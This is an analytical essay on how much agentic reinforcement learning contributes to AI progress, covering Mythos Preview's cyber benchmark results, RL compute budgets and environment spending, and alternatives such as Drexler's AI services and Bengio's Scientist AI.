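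However, the steps and attempts weren't independent. Nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes relied on the same two bugs, so learning to exploit those two was enough to change most of the results. Anthropic also ran the test without those bugs, and Mythos Preview still did better than Opus 4.6. Across both versions of the test, Mythos Preview exploited four bugs, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably.

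Independent tests also show a jump. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs simulated attacks on computer networks. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it calls the model a step up at a time when cyber performance was already improving rapidly. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that the model solved 73% of AISI's expert-level challenges and was the first to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company.

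AISI later tested a newer version of the model. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives the new results:

| Simulated attack | Early Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Later Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (company network) | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial controls) | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded this trend, but that it isn't clear whether a faster trend has begun.

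Inference compute contributed to these scores. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 and the early Mythos Preview each completed about 22 of the 32 steps on average with a budget of 100 million tokens. It also reports that success became more likely as the models used more tokens. The simulated networks had no active defenders.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploits, to compare Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The April version of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to its partners, was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5), and the early version of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5.

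The two versions of Mythos Preview presumably share a pretrained base, so the later version's advantage should come from training that followed the early checkpoint. The difference on The Last Ones alone could easily be luck, because two models that each had a 45% chance of success per attempt would differ by at least three successes over ten attempts each about a quarter of the time. But Epoch AI finds the later version much stronger across its combined evidence. Much of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 therefore seems to have come late in training.

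### Targeted RL or a stronger base

Soon after the preview, one outside researcher argued that Mythos's larger base brought broad but modest gains, while its jump in cyber ability came from RL, because Anthropic had for the first time seriously trained a model on attacking and defending software. The researcher also thought Mythos was probably the first publicly shown model with 10 trillion parameters or more. This is speculation, as the researcher had no inside information.

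The argument rests partly on the pattern of scores, which rose most in cybersecurity, substantially in software engineering and less in most other areas. A larger base model should raise scores more evenly. Cybersecurity is also well suited to RL, because there is plenty of open-source software to attack and checking whether an attack worked is much easier than devising one. Anthropic already had sandboxes for training coding agents and experience building cyber tasks for its safety tests. Its models were also good enough at coding to succeed occasionally from the start, which RL requires.

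Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic contradict the claim about cyber training: "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They say the skills followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Outsiders can't verify this, but it is a specific statement from people in a position to know, so it should count for more than an inference from the scores.

But their statement doesn't settle whether the base model or RL was responsible. Agentic RL on ordinary software tasks could have improved all three of the abilities they name. A model that has learned to run a program, read the error and try again can use the same process to develop an exploit. Anthropic may therefore have done no special cyber training, and much of the jump may still have come from agentic RL.

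The cyber gains were uneven, which fits this possibility. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview's progress was much less clear in discovering weaknesses than in exploiting them. The security company AISLE claims that some small open models can also recognise several of the weaknesses Anthropic showcased. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily audited, reported that Mythos Preview found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms. Project partners found many more weaknesses once they had access to the model, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits, which could have paid for much more searching.

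Agent training might help more with writing exploits than with spotting flaws in code, because writing an exploit takes repeated trial and correction. A larger base model should help with both. The comparison isn't decisive, because no good benchmark for finding flaws still leaves strong models room to improve.

Scores on CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack tasks from the security firm Irregular, also suggest that base model size alone doesn't explain the gains. Epoch AI lists Gemini 3 Pro at 0%, Claude Opus 4.8 at 16.6%, Mythos Preview at 29.2% and its successor Mythos 5 at 36.7%. If Gemini 3 Pro really had a very large base and little RL, its base wasn't enough for this kind of work. But it came out five months before Mythos Preview, and its base may have been much smaller than Mythos Preview's or trained on less code.

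The speculative account predicts that, with similar environments and RL, developers could bring existing open base models close to Mythos Preview's cyber ability within about a year. GPT-5.5 quickly reached the early version's level, but that isn't a proper test because OpenAI had reportedly trained a new base model as well. A convincing test would apply cyber RL to an open base model from before April 2026.

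### Gains within and between generations

Comparing releases that share a base model avoids some of this uncertainty. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, wrote in November 2026 that all progress between models in the same generation comes from post-training. Its examples are the improvements from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 and from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6. It gives no source for the claim that each pair shares a base.

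Version numbers don't reliably show whether a model has a new base. GPT-5 reportedly used an old base despite its new major version number, while GPT-5.5 reportedly used a new base despite being a minor version. Even when two models start from the same pretrained weights, the laboratory can do more mid-training between them, as OpenAI apparently did for o3.

Post-training also includes methods other than RL, such as supervised fine-tuning (SFT). ChinaTalk reports that Mistral Large 4 owed most of its post-training gains to RL, while Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 seems to have gained more from SFT. One explanation it offers is that Chinese laboratories do more distillation. So gains within a model generation don't necessarily come from RL, let alone agentic RL.

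Anthropic's index allows a rough comparison of the two kinds of step. The company announced Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview and placed it 1.0 point above the earlier trend, within the margin of error. If Opus 4.6 was on the trend line, these are the two steps from it:

| Step from Opus 4.6 | Time | On the earlier trend | Above the trend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 (base probably unchanged) | 70 days | 2.6 | 1.0 | 3.6 points |
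| Mythos Preview (base probably new) | 61 days | 2.3 | 5.8 | 8.1 points |

The step to Mythos Preview was more than twice as large and took slightly less time. This is good evidence that the Mythos project involved something beyond the usual update, and a larger base is an obvious candidate. But the extra 4.5 points don't measure what the base added, because Anthropic also changed the post-training and credits research advances that it may not have applied to Opus 4.7.

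Opus 4.7 may also have benefited from Mythos. Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on 24 February, seven weeks before it announced Opus 4.7. If Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 on the larger model's outputs, some of the 3.6 points came from the new base through distillation, and the table understates what a new base can add.

A new base model doesn't always bring the largest gains. A new kind of training can also bring a large gain without a new base, as o1's 13.9-point lead over GPT-4o suggests if the two share a base. That lead is measured on Epoch AI's public scale, so it can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 8.1.

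### Whether a larger base and RL multiply each other

If RL adds more to a larger base model, dividing the credit between RL and the base model is partly arbitrary, as in the earlier example of the two stages that lengthened a time horizon. Whether RL and a larger base appear to reinforce each other can depend on the measurement scale.

Suppose a larger base triples a model's odds of success on a task, and RL quadruples them. A 1% chance of success means odds of 1 to 99, and an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1. The two improvements together multiply the odds by 12:

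| Starting success rate | Larger base only | RL only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 3.9% | 10.8% |
| 80% | 92.3% | 94.1% | 98.0% |

On the hard task, a larger base and RL together add 9.8 points, twice the sum of their separate gains. On the easy task, they add 18.0 points, less than the 26.4-point sum of their separate gains. Yet each multiplies the odds of success by the same factor in both rows. A jump on very hard tasks, such as writing exploits, may therefore make it look as if a large base and RL reinforce each other when each has had its usual effect.

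The formula for Epoch AI's index avoids this problem, because it ties a model's ability to the logarithm of its odds. In that formula, improvements that multiply the odds add up as points. Real reinforcement means that the same RL adds more index points to the larger base. Measuring it takes four models, with a small and a large base, each with and without the same RL:

reinforcement = (large with RL − large without RL) − (small with RL − small without RL)

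By February 2025, OpenAI had released three of the four combinations: GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-4.5. The missing one is GPT-4.5 with o1's RL. GPT-5.5 may be roughly that combination, but OpenAI had more than a year in between to improve its data and methods, so GPT-5.5 can't substitute for the missing model.

Smaller experiments give mixed results on whether larger models gain more from RL. In CUA-Gym's training for computer use, SFT and RL multiplied the smaller Qwen model's odds of success on OSWorld-Verified by about 1.4 and the larger model's by about 1.6, which suggests that larger models benefit somewhat more. On WebArena, however, the larger model gained fewer points than the smaller one. Bansal and colleagues found that RL added no more to a model four times as large, although both models were tiny by frontier standards.

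A larger base model should still make RL more effective on the hardest tasks, because RL needs a base that sometimes succeeds. The effect should be strongest near the limit of what the smaller model can do, and a benchmark average could easily hide it.

The cost of RL favors smaller base models. SemiAnalysis' *RL Systems Mind the Gap* reports Dario Amodei as saying that performance rises with the logarithm of how long RL runs, so each doubling of RL adds about the same amount. A model that uses twice as many parameters per token costs roughly twice as much to run. On a fixed budget, it can make only about half as many attempts during RL, so it loses the gain from one doubling. The larger base is worth using only if it makes up for that loss.

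Cheaper computation makes this less of an obstacle. ChinaTalk cites a study in which generating the model's attempts took more than 70% of the time spent on RL, and Nvidia told Axios that its new chips cut the per-token cost of running models like GPT-5.5 by a factor of up to 35. Laboratories may have returned to larger base models in 2026 partly because they could finally afford to run extensive RL on them.

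## What the laboratories spent on RL, and what spending can show

Before o1, post-training typically used about a hundredth as much compute as pretraining. Some developers now report using at least as much compute for RL as for pretraining, and laboratories also pay suppliers large sums for RL environments. These budgets are among the few facts about RL that companies sometimes disclose, but they are weak evidence of how much RL improved a model.

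### RL compute as a share of pretraining

RL added little to the cost of training the first reasoning models. Ord estimates in *How well does RL scale* that RL raised their total training cost by about 1%. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the RL compute for DeepSeek's R1-Zero at 3.75% of the pretraining compute.

xAI announced a much larger RL share for Grok 4 in July 2025. Quantum Zeitgeist's *xAI Launches Grok 4 to Enhance Reasoning and Multimodal Understanding* says xAI used a cluster of 200,000 GPUs to run RL "at pretraining scale". That phrase could refer to the size of the cluster rather than to total compute, but TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier posting record benchmark scores* (2025) describes equal spending on pretraining and RL. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports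 xAI's statement that Grok 4 took ten times as much RL compute as Grok 3. If the two models' pretraining runs were about the same size, Grok 3's RL took roughly a tenth as much compute as its pretraining.

The estimates below for Gemini and Qwen come from Kourabi and Patel, and the Composer figures come from Cursor.

| Model | Date | Compute compared with pretraining | Kind of source | How much was agentic |
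|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reasoning models | 2024–25 | about 1% | Outside estimate | Not stated |
| DeepSeek R1-Zero | January 2025 | 3.75% | Calculation from published GPU hours | None disclosed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | likely under 5% | Analysts' estimate | Not stated |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 100% | Company statement, relayed by others | Some tool use, share not stated |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | over 10% | Company report | Mixed, share not stated |
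| Qwen models | January 2026 | around 5% | Analysts' estimate | Not stated |
| Composer 1.5 | February 2026 | over 100% | Company statement | Probably most of it |
| Composer 2.5 | May 2026 | about 570% | Calculation from company statement | Mixed with further pretraining |

The last figure is the least certain. Cursor says 85% of Composer 2.5's compute went into additional training and RL. If the other 15% is the pretraining of the open base model, the ratio is 85/15, or about 5.7. But "additional training" presumably includes the further pretraining that Cursor does before RL, so RL's share is unknown. The figures for Gemini, Qwen, V3.2 and Composer 1.5 also cover all post-training, so RL alone took less.

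None of these sources gives the agentic share of RL for a general-purpose model. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* notes that xAI trained Grok 4, unlike Grok 3, to use certain tools. But xAI also added checkable problems in subjects beyond mathematics and coding, and many of those problems may have been single-turn. Only Cursor's RL was clearly mostly agentic, and Cursor makes specialist coding agents. The table omits OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2026 models because neither company has disclosed a ratio.

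### The price of tasks and environments

Spending on environments is a better guide to agentic RL than total RL compute, because text-only problems need hardly any environment. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Their interviewees said a single task usually costs $200 to $2,000, and rarely $20,000 for complex software work. Exclusive use costs four to five times as much.

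$1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks at $200 to $2,000 each, though some of the money would go on environments. DeepSeek used roughly 85,000 agent tasks for V3.2. The plan also looks large next to typical contracts, which founders said were often worth seven figures a quarter. Kourabi and Patel think Anthropic works with more than a dozen suppliers, and splitting $1 billion among twelve would give each about $21 million a quarter. Anthropic may have been planning a big expansion, or it may not have spent the full amount.

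The compute for training on a task can cost more than the task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, put it at $2,400 per task. They assumed attempts of 500,000 tokens, 64 attempts per task, Grok 4's public price of $15 per million output tokens, and five training runs that reuse the task:

- one run: 500,000 × 64 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480
- five runs: 5 × $480 = $2,400

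Barber and Denain cite this as an estimate of current spending, but it was a forecast for a year ahead. Erdil and colleagues estimated about $500 for August 2025, when attempts averaged about 100,000 tokens. The result also depends heavily on the number of attempts per question. They use 64, taken from DeepSeek's R1, but DeepSeek reported 16 for R1-Zero, which would reduce the $2,400 to $600. The public price is what xAI could have charged for the computation, which is probably more than the computation cost xAI.

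Erdil and colleagues conclude that laboratories should pay for expensive tasks, because a poor task wastes the compute spent on it. Their company, Mechanize, sells such tasks, but the argument is still reasonable, since a task with a faulty grader takes as much compute to run as a good one.

OpenAI's projected compute budget for research and development in 2026 is about $19 billion, roughly double the 2025 figure. Barber and Denain cite this figure to show that compute costs far more than RL environments. The budget also covers pretraining and experiments, so it doesn't show how much OpenAI will spend on RL. Epoch AI finds that final training runs use less than half of research compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai.

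Suppliers' work has also shifted towards RL. Chetan Rane, who runs agent and environment products at the data company Scale AI, said that more than half of Scale AI's training work involved RL, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). These shares cover only Scale AI's own work, and a change of customers could explain part of the rise, since Kourabi and Patel report that several laboratories mostly stopped using Scale AI after Meta absorbed much of the company.

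### Why a budget doesn't measure a contribution

RL has diminishing returns, so a given share of RL spending can produce a much larger or smaller share of the improvement. Suppose each tenfold increase in RL compute adds five points to a score, and a laboratory raises its budget from 1 unit to 100. The first nine extra units add five points, and the next 90 add another five. OpenAI used ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, but o3 added only about a third as many points on Epoch AI's index. That fits the pattern, though more than RL changed between the two models.

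The ratio of RL compute to pretraining compute also depends on the size of the base model. RL that uses 5% as much compute as one pretraining run would use 50% as much as a pretraining run a tenth of the size. A high ratio such as Composer 1.5's may therefore partly reflect a relatively small base model.

A year's spending on environments is hard to assign even to a single model, because the purchases can improve several models at several stages of training. Kourabi and Patel say that laboratories buy copies of websites once, reuse them for later models, and feed old trajectories into mid-training.

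### Ord's argument about information

Ord argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, that a model gets far less information per unit of compute from RL than from pretraining. During pretraining, the model sees the correct token after each prediction. Identifying one token out of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits, but most text is fairly predictable to a partly trained model, so Ord estimates that each token supplies about 3 bits for most of pretraining.

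In RL with a pass/fail grader, the model may write thousands of tokens before it receives any feedback. If it passes with probability p, the result supplies on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

This is 1 bit when p is 50% and less at any other pass rate. At a pass rate of 2.5%, close to the minimum that environment builders want, it is 0.17 bits.

An attempt of 10,000 tokens therefore supplies at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 1/30,000 of what pretraining supplies. For an attempt of a million tokens, which is Ord's guess at how much o3 writes on METR's longer tasks, the fraction is about 1/3,000,000. Overall, he puts the loss of information at a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. If he is right, the loss is greatest for agentic RL, where attempts are longest.

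Ord acknowledges that these numbers are upper limits on what a model could learn, and he lists several reasons to give them less weight. A model may not absorb all the information in its pretraining text. Partial credit can supply more than one bit per attempt. The information in a reward is also better targeted, because it always concerns success at the task, whereas much internet text is of little use.

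R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts during RL training (10,400 steps of 512), so its correctness rewards supplied at most 5.3 million bits. At 3 bits per token, V3's pretraining supplied about 44 trillion bits, some 8 million times as many. Yet RL raised R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 about fivefold. Either a model can learn a great deal from a few well-chosen bits, or those bits were enough to bring out abilities it already had from pretraining. In both cases, the number of bits is a poor measure of how much RL contributed.

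Ord reconciles his argument with RL's success by suggesting that RL makes models much better at the tasks they are trained on without making them more generally capable. He points to Google DeepMind's early game-playing agents, which became superhuman at single Atari games but usually had more difficulty learning a second game after training on the first. He expects RL to produce fewer surprising new abilities of the kind that came with GPT-3 and GPT-4.

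Experiments only partly support Ord. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* applied the same mathematics RL to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tests one improved while the other got worse. This fits Ord's view that RL doesn't reliably produce broad gains. However, SFT on worked solutions generally did more damage outside mathematics, even though it supplies information with every token. It made Gemma worse in every other area tested, though Qwen improved on some tests of knowledge and planning. A shortage of information per token therefore can't be the main reason for narrow gains, and training on a single subject is a simpler explanation.

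### How predictable the returns are

Inefficient training can still be worth buying if a laboratory knows what it will get. Khatri and colleagues studied this in experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU hours. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and measured its pass rate on 1,000 problems held out from the same collection. An S-shaped curve fitted the results:

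R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the RL compute used so far, R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For the best recipe, called ScaleRL, the ceiling was 0.61, and B was about 2 in a run of 16,000 GPU hours. With B at exactly 2, the model makes these shares of its eventual gain:

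| RL compute | Share of the eventual gain |
|---|---|
| Half of C_mid | 20% |
| C_mid | 50% |
| Twice C_mid | 80% |
| Four times C_mid | 94% |

The first two doublings each add 30% of the gain, and the third adds 14%. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU hours of a long run and correctly predicted the results up to 100,000.

The same experiments show that performance depends on more than the amount of compute. With an earlier recipe, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the performance ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Meta's Llama 4 Scout, a larger model, outperformed the small one using a sixth as much RL compute.

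Ord's reading of OpenAI's charts for o1 gives a more pessimistic estimate. Epoch AI explains that 100 times as much RL raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%, while 100 times as much inference compute raised it from about 20% to 80%. Ord treats the first slope as half the second and concludes that RL compute would have to grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference compute. Without that rounding, the scores imply about 4,000-fold. Epoch AI objects that the charts have few points and no numbers on the compute axis, and that better methods can steepen the curve. ScaleRL's slope was more than twice that of ordinary GRPO on comparable tests, though with much less compute than OpenAI used.

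Predictions are less reliable on tasks unlike those in training. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* fitted curves to the first 200 steps of two runs, then continued both to step 350, or nearly twice the compute. The predictions were reliable in mathematics but less so in coding and planning. One run's scores kept rising linearly with the logarithm of compute. The other run, which mixed mathematics with code, began to level off, so a straight line overestimated its later scores.

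Pretraining also affects the returns on RL. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that the better a small model predicts text after pretraining, the better it performs after extensive RL. The link was weaker for the same models after SFT but before RL.

Khatri and colleagues studied only single-turn problems in mathematics and code, and left agentic RL to future work. Cursor says its agentic RL brought predictable improvements in Composer 1.5, but its announcement gives no fitted curve. The best evidence for predictable returns therefore comes from single-turn RL, which needs no environment.

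### What the budgets reveal about beliefs

A company that spends sensibly moves money between training stages until the last dollar spent on each improves the model equally. Its budget therefore reflects what it expects from the next dollar, not what earlier spending achieved. By that reasoning, xAI's spending on Grok 4 shows that it expected more RL to be worth the money even at pretraining scale. Such expectations can be wrong, and OpenAI's expensive but short-lived GPT-4.5 may be an example.

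Circumstances also limit a company's choices. Cursor starts from open models that others have pretrained, so most of its own compute was always likely to go into later stages. Google's low spending on post-training might reflect confidence in pretraining, but Kourabi and Patel also describe decentralised buying and internal politics.

Purchases of environments are better evidence about agentic RL. According to Barber and Denain's interviewees, coding remains a major source of demand, demand for office workflows is growing quickly, and demand for mathematics may be shrinking. One founder said that mathematics tasks are easy to create but that skills learned from them don't transfer as well. Laboratories seem to expect their next useful gains to come from practice in environments.

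Laboratories may buy environments without believing that agentic RL makes models more capable in general. Another founder said that laboratories focus on what is valuable and quantifiable, and Rane sees them specialising, some in coding and others in business customers. A laboratory that expected practice in a code repository to teach a model accounting would have little reason to buy accounting environments. The variety of environments that laboratories buy therefore suggests that they expect only limited transfer from one kind of work to another.

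## Whether further progress requires training models as agents

Laboratories buy environments because they expect useful gains from them, but another method might bring the same gains. The claim that further progress requires agentic RL is much stronger. It rests on five premises:

1. Human text yields diminishing returns.
2. The abilities that models still lack mostly concern long tasks.
3. Models learn those abilities only by acting and seeing the results.
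4. No other method supplies them at a similar cost.
5. Competition rewards whoever uses the method.

Writers have defended different parts of this argument. The RL researchers Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that human data is approaching its limit and that agents must learn from their own experience. Gwern argues in the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that acting makes AI systems more intelligent as well as more profitable. Dwarkesh Patel describes the laboratories' version in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* as a bet that a model trained on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments will learn to make progress for weeks on open-ended work, despite errors and ambiguity. He doubts that this training will be enough.

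### Human text and experience

Silver and Sutton say that AI developers have used, or soon will use, most of the data good enough to improve a strong model. Human data also can't contain theorems or technologies that nobody has discovered. They expect models to outgrow any fixed method of making synthetic data, whereas an agent's own experience becomes more advanced as the agent improves. Their example is AlphaProof, one of the two Google DeepMind systems that attempted the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more through RL.

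The larger base models of 2026 suggest that pretraining can still bring large gains, which is an obvious objection to the claim that further progress requires training models as agents. RL has diminishing returns too, so diminishing returns from pretraining don't by themselves favour RL over more pretraining.

Even a laboratory that had run out of useful text might not need interactive environments. Silver and Sutton quote DeepSeek's description of R1 as evidence that a model can develop its own problem-solving strategies if it has the right incentives. But DeepSeek trained R1 on single-turn problems, so Silver and Sutton's case for learning from experience supports RL in general more than agentic RL.

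In other respects, Silver and Sutton's proposal goes beyond what laboratories now do. They want agents to learn continuously over months or years, with rewards based on the real effects of their actions rather than on an expert's opinion in advance. For a cake recipe, the reward would come from someone who ate the cake. They think relying on experts limits an agent, because it gets no credit for a good strategy that the expert fails to appreciate. Agentic RL in a code repository partly meets this standard, since the tests measure what the agent's changes do. But each attempt is a separate episode that begins from the same starting state. If Silver and Sutton are right, progress may eventually require something beyond today's agentic RL.

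### Long tasks and other missing abilities

Models still have trouble with long tasks. The imitation-trained Nemotron model that roughly matched GPT-5 at repairing known bugs solved only 15.7% of the longer tasks in DeepSWE. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's own agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the tasks they completed that would take a person four to eight hours.

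Long tasks may be harder, though, simply because they have more steps where a model can make a mistake. If so, any training that makes individual steps more reliable should improve performance on long tasks, even if the model is never trained on them.

Some of the abilities models lack have little to do with task length. METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed were useful, which looks more like poor judgement than a failure to keep going. Dwarkesh Patel emphasises that models don't learn on the job. Their weights stay fixed while people use them, so a model loses most of what it finds out about a company when the session ends. Optimists reply that a long enough context window could hold six months of work experience. Patel objects that a model can't keep adding to its context as it learns from more users, and that people compress what they learn, which helps them apply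 it elsewhere. If Patel is right, models could become excellent at week-long tasks and still not improve with experience as employees do.

### Whether models must learn by acting

Gwern argues that a system learns more efficiently if it can choose what to look at next. Suppose one of 1,000 successive changes to a program introduced a bug. An agent can test the version halfway through for the bug and rule out half of the changes. Repeating this finds the faulty change in at most ten tests. If the agent had to choose all its tests in advance, it would need 999 to be certain of finding the faulty change.

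This example shows that acting on results is useful. It isn't evidence for training a model by having it act, because a short script can do the same search and a model can learn the method from a textbook.

Gwern also offers a simple proof that agents can't be worse than tools, meaning systems that only give people information. An agent can choose to do nothing but answer questions, so its options B include all of the tool's options A. If V is the value of an option, then

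max V(b) over all b in B ≥ max V(a) over all a in A

Gwern acknowledges that the agent needs enough data to learn to recognize when acting doesn't help, and enough time to benefit from exploring. The inequality compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, and training may not produce either. For example, RL in one simple environment lowered a Llama model's scores in three others.

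The essay's notion of agency is also much broader than agentic RL. It includes automatic selection of training examples and attention mechanisms, which let a network concentrate on parts of its input. Every current language model has attention mechanisms, and they don't require agentic training. Gwern calls RL "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch" but the least bad way to learn to control something complex. Laboratories' current practice is consistent with this, since they apply RL to models that have already learned a great deal from text.

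Experiments suggest that acting is a good way for models to learn the skills agents need, but not the only way. Zhu and colleagues found that RL made small agents better at recovering from mistakes, and in March 2026 being good at static puzzles hardly helped models play the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. But o1 did well on METR's agent tasks with no disclosed training on tools, and training models to imitate examples produced strong software agents.

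### The cost of the alternatives

Copying a better agent often costs less than agentic RL, but the leader has no better agent to copy. The premise about cost is therefore more convincing for the frontier as a whole than for most individual companies.

Dwarkesh Patel suggests that agentic RL may not supply the missing abilities either. He estimates that models learn from training examples about a millionth as efficiently as people do. Optimists answer that a laboratory pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. That argument holds if agents can attempt a task thousands of times from the same starting point, a condition he also uses to explain slow progress in computer use. It doesn't hold for building a business, winning a court case or getting a candidate elected. If each result took two years, 100 successive rounds of learning would take 200 years, no matter how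 many agents worked in parallel.

Laboratories hope that skills learned in simulated environments will carry over to such work. As evidence against this, Dwarkesh Patel cites Dario Amodei's remark that models may get worse if developers train them on short contexts and then run them on long ones, though Patel admits he may be reading too much into it. The remark is about how much text a model can handle, so it is weak evidence about whether practice on short tasks helps with long ones.

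He proposes that models update their weights from what they learn in use. He estimates that laboratories spend 30 to 50% of their compute on inference, and that this currently does little to improve the models. Training on data from inference would reduce the need for simulated environments, but models would still learn from the results of their actions. His objections therefore apply more to the laboratories' current training environments than to learning by acting.

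### What competition rewards

Gwern's economic argument is that people want results, not advice. A driver wants to arrive, and directions are only a means to that. Keeping a person in the process also limits how fast it can go. If the person takes a share h of the original time and the AI makes everything else k times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h) / k)

If a person's work takes up half the time in a process, making the AI's half 100 times faster makes the whole process only 1.98 times as fast. People can also make the results worse. Gwern describes chess contests in which people teamed up with programs. The human partners helped at first, but from around 2007 their mistakes increasingly lost games.

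*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, similarly says that laboratories make their models agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. But customers pay for what an agent can do, regardless of how its developer trained it, so competition favours agentic RL only if it produces better agents for the money. Gwern also accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters can slow the adoption of agents, though the commercial pressure remains.

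### Three claims about progress

People who say that progress requires agentic RL may mean progress in general, progress at long tasks or commercial progress. The claim is weakest for progress in general. DeepSeek's Speciale improved at contest mathematics without training on agent tasks, and larger base models seem to have brought broad gains. Without agentic RL, laboratories would have spent that budget on something else, and progress might have been slower but probably wouldn't have stopped.

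The claim about long tasks has better support. Surge AI's RL run on Kimi K2.7 Code improved an already capable agent, and the gains appear to have been larger on long tasks than on ordinary bug fixes. Because the run was not compared with imitation, it shows that agentic RL helps but not that it is necessary.

Whether commercial progress requires agentic RL depends on what a company sells and whom it competes with. A laboratory that wants the best coding agent probably needs agentic RL, because its rivals use it. A company that sells a cheaper agent can imitate the leader instead. A laboratory that avoids agentic RL could lose customers even while its models continue to improve at mathematics and science.

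### Drexler's AI services

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposed "comprehensive AI services" as an alternative to a single general agent. These are many separate systems, each doing a limited job with limited time and resources. One might translate a document and another might design a circuit. Together they could do any work that people want done, including developing new services. AI could therefore help improve AI without any one system pursuing a long-term goal.

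To match a trained agent, the services would have to divide a long task into parts and adjust when a part turned out differently than expected. Kimi-Dev's fixed workflow never solved the SymPy bug, whereas an agent could detect that its first fix had failed and look elsewhere. The services would need a component to revise the plan, and that component would do much of what an agent does.

Drexler's proposal doesn't rule out agentic RL, because he distinguishes using RL to train a system from the trained system itself seeking reward. A laboratory could use agentic RL to train a service that spends an hour fixing a bug and then stops. His proposal is an alternative to using one general agent for everything, but not necessarily to training models as agents.

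He also doesn't dismiss worries about agents. The forum post *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying that he assumes their importance and doesn't debate it. The post argues that anyone who could build safe general AI out of tools could probably use the same methods to build dangerous agents.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025, departs further from current training. One part of the system generates theories to explain data, and another uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Bengio and his colleagues want to use it to help scientists, check the actions of AI agents, and study how to build more advanced AI safely.

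They also argue that such a system could design experiments without RL agents. Suppose theories A and B are equally likely, and an experiment would give a positive result 90% of the time if A is true and 10% of the time if B is true. Its result would supply 0.53 bits of information about which theory is right, by the entropy formula from Ord's argument. A second experiment with chances of 60% and 40% would supply only 0.03 bits. An ordinary program can compare these numbers and choose the more informative experiment.

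*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) made the design more specific. It describes a predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true in a given context. The training data distinguishes "someone claimed X" from "X is true". When a person expresses a goal, the predictor should treat this as a fact to explain, not as a goal to imitate. Training rewards accurate explanations of a fixed set of data and never depends on what happens after the predictor gives an answer.

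Separate code, which people can inspect, decides how to use the predictions. It includes a guardrail that compares the risk of giving an answer with the risk of withholding it. Suppose the predictor puts the chance of harm at 1% if the system answers and 0.1% if it doesn't. The odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 999, and the difference between their logarithms is

ln(1/99) − ln(1/999) = 2.3

If the developers had set the limit at 2, the system would withhold the answer.

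The paper proves that, under its assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. It argues that serious harm would require coordinated errors across many answers, and that nothing in training favours such errors. The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or larger agents that include the predictor. The paper specifies what separating claims from facts must achieve but doesn't provide a finished algorithm for it.

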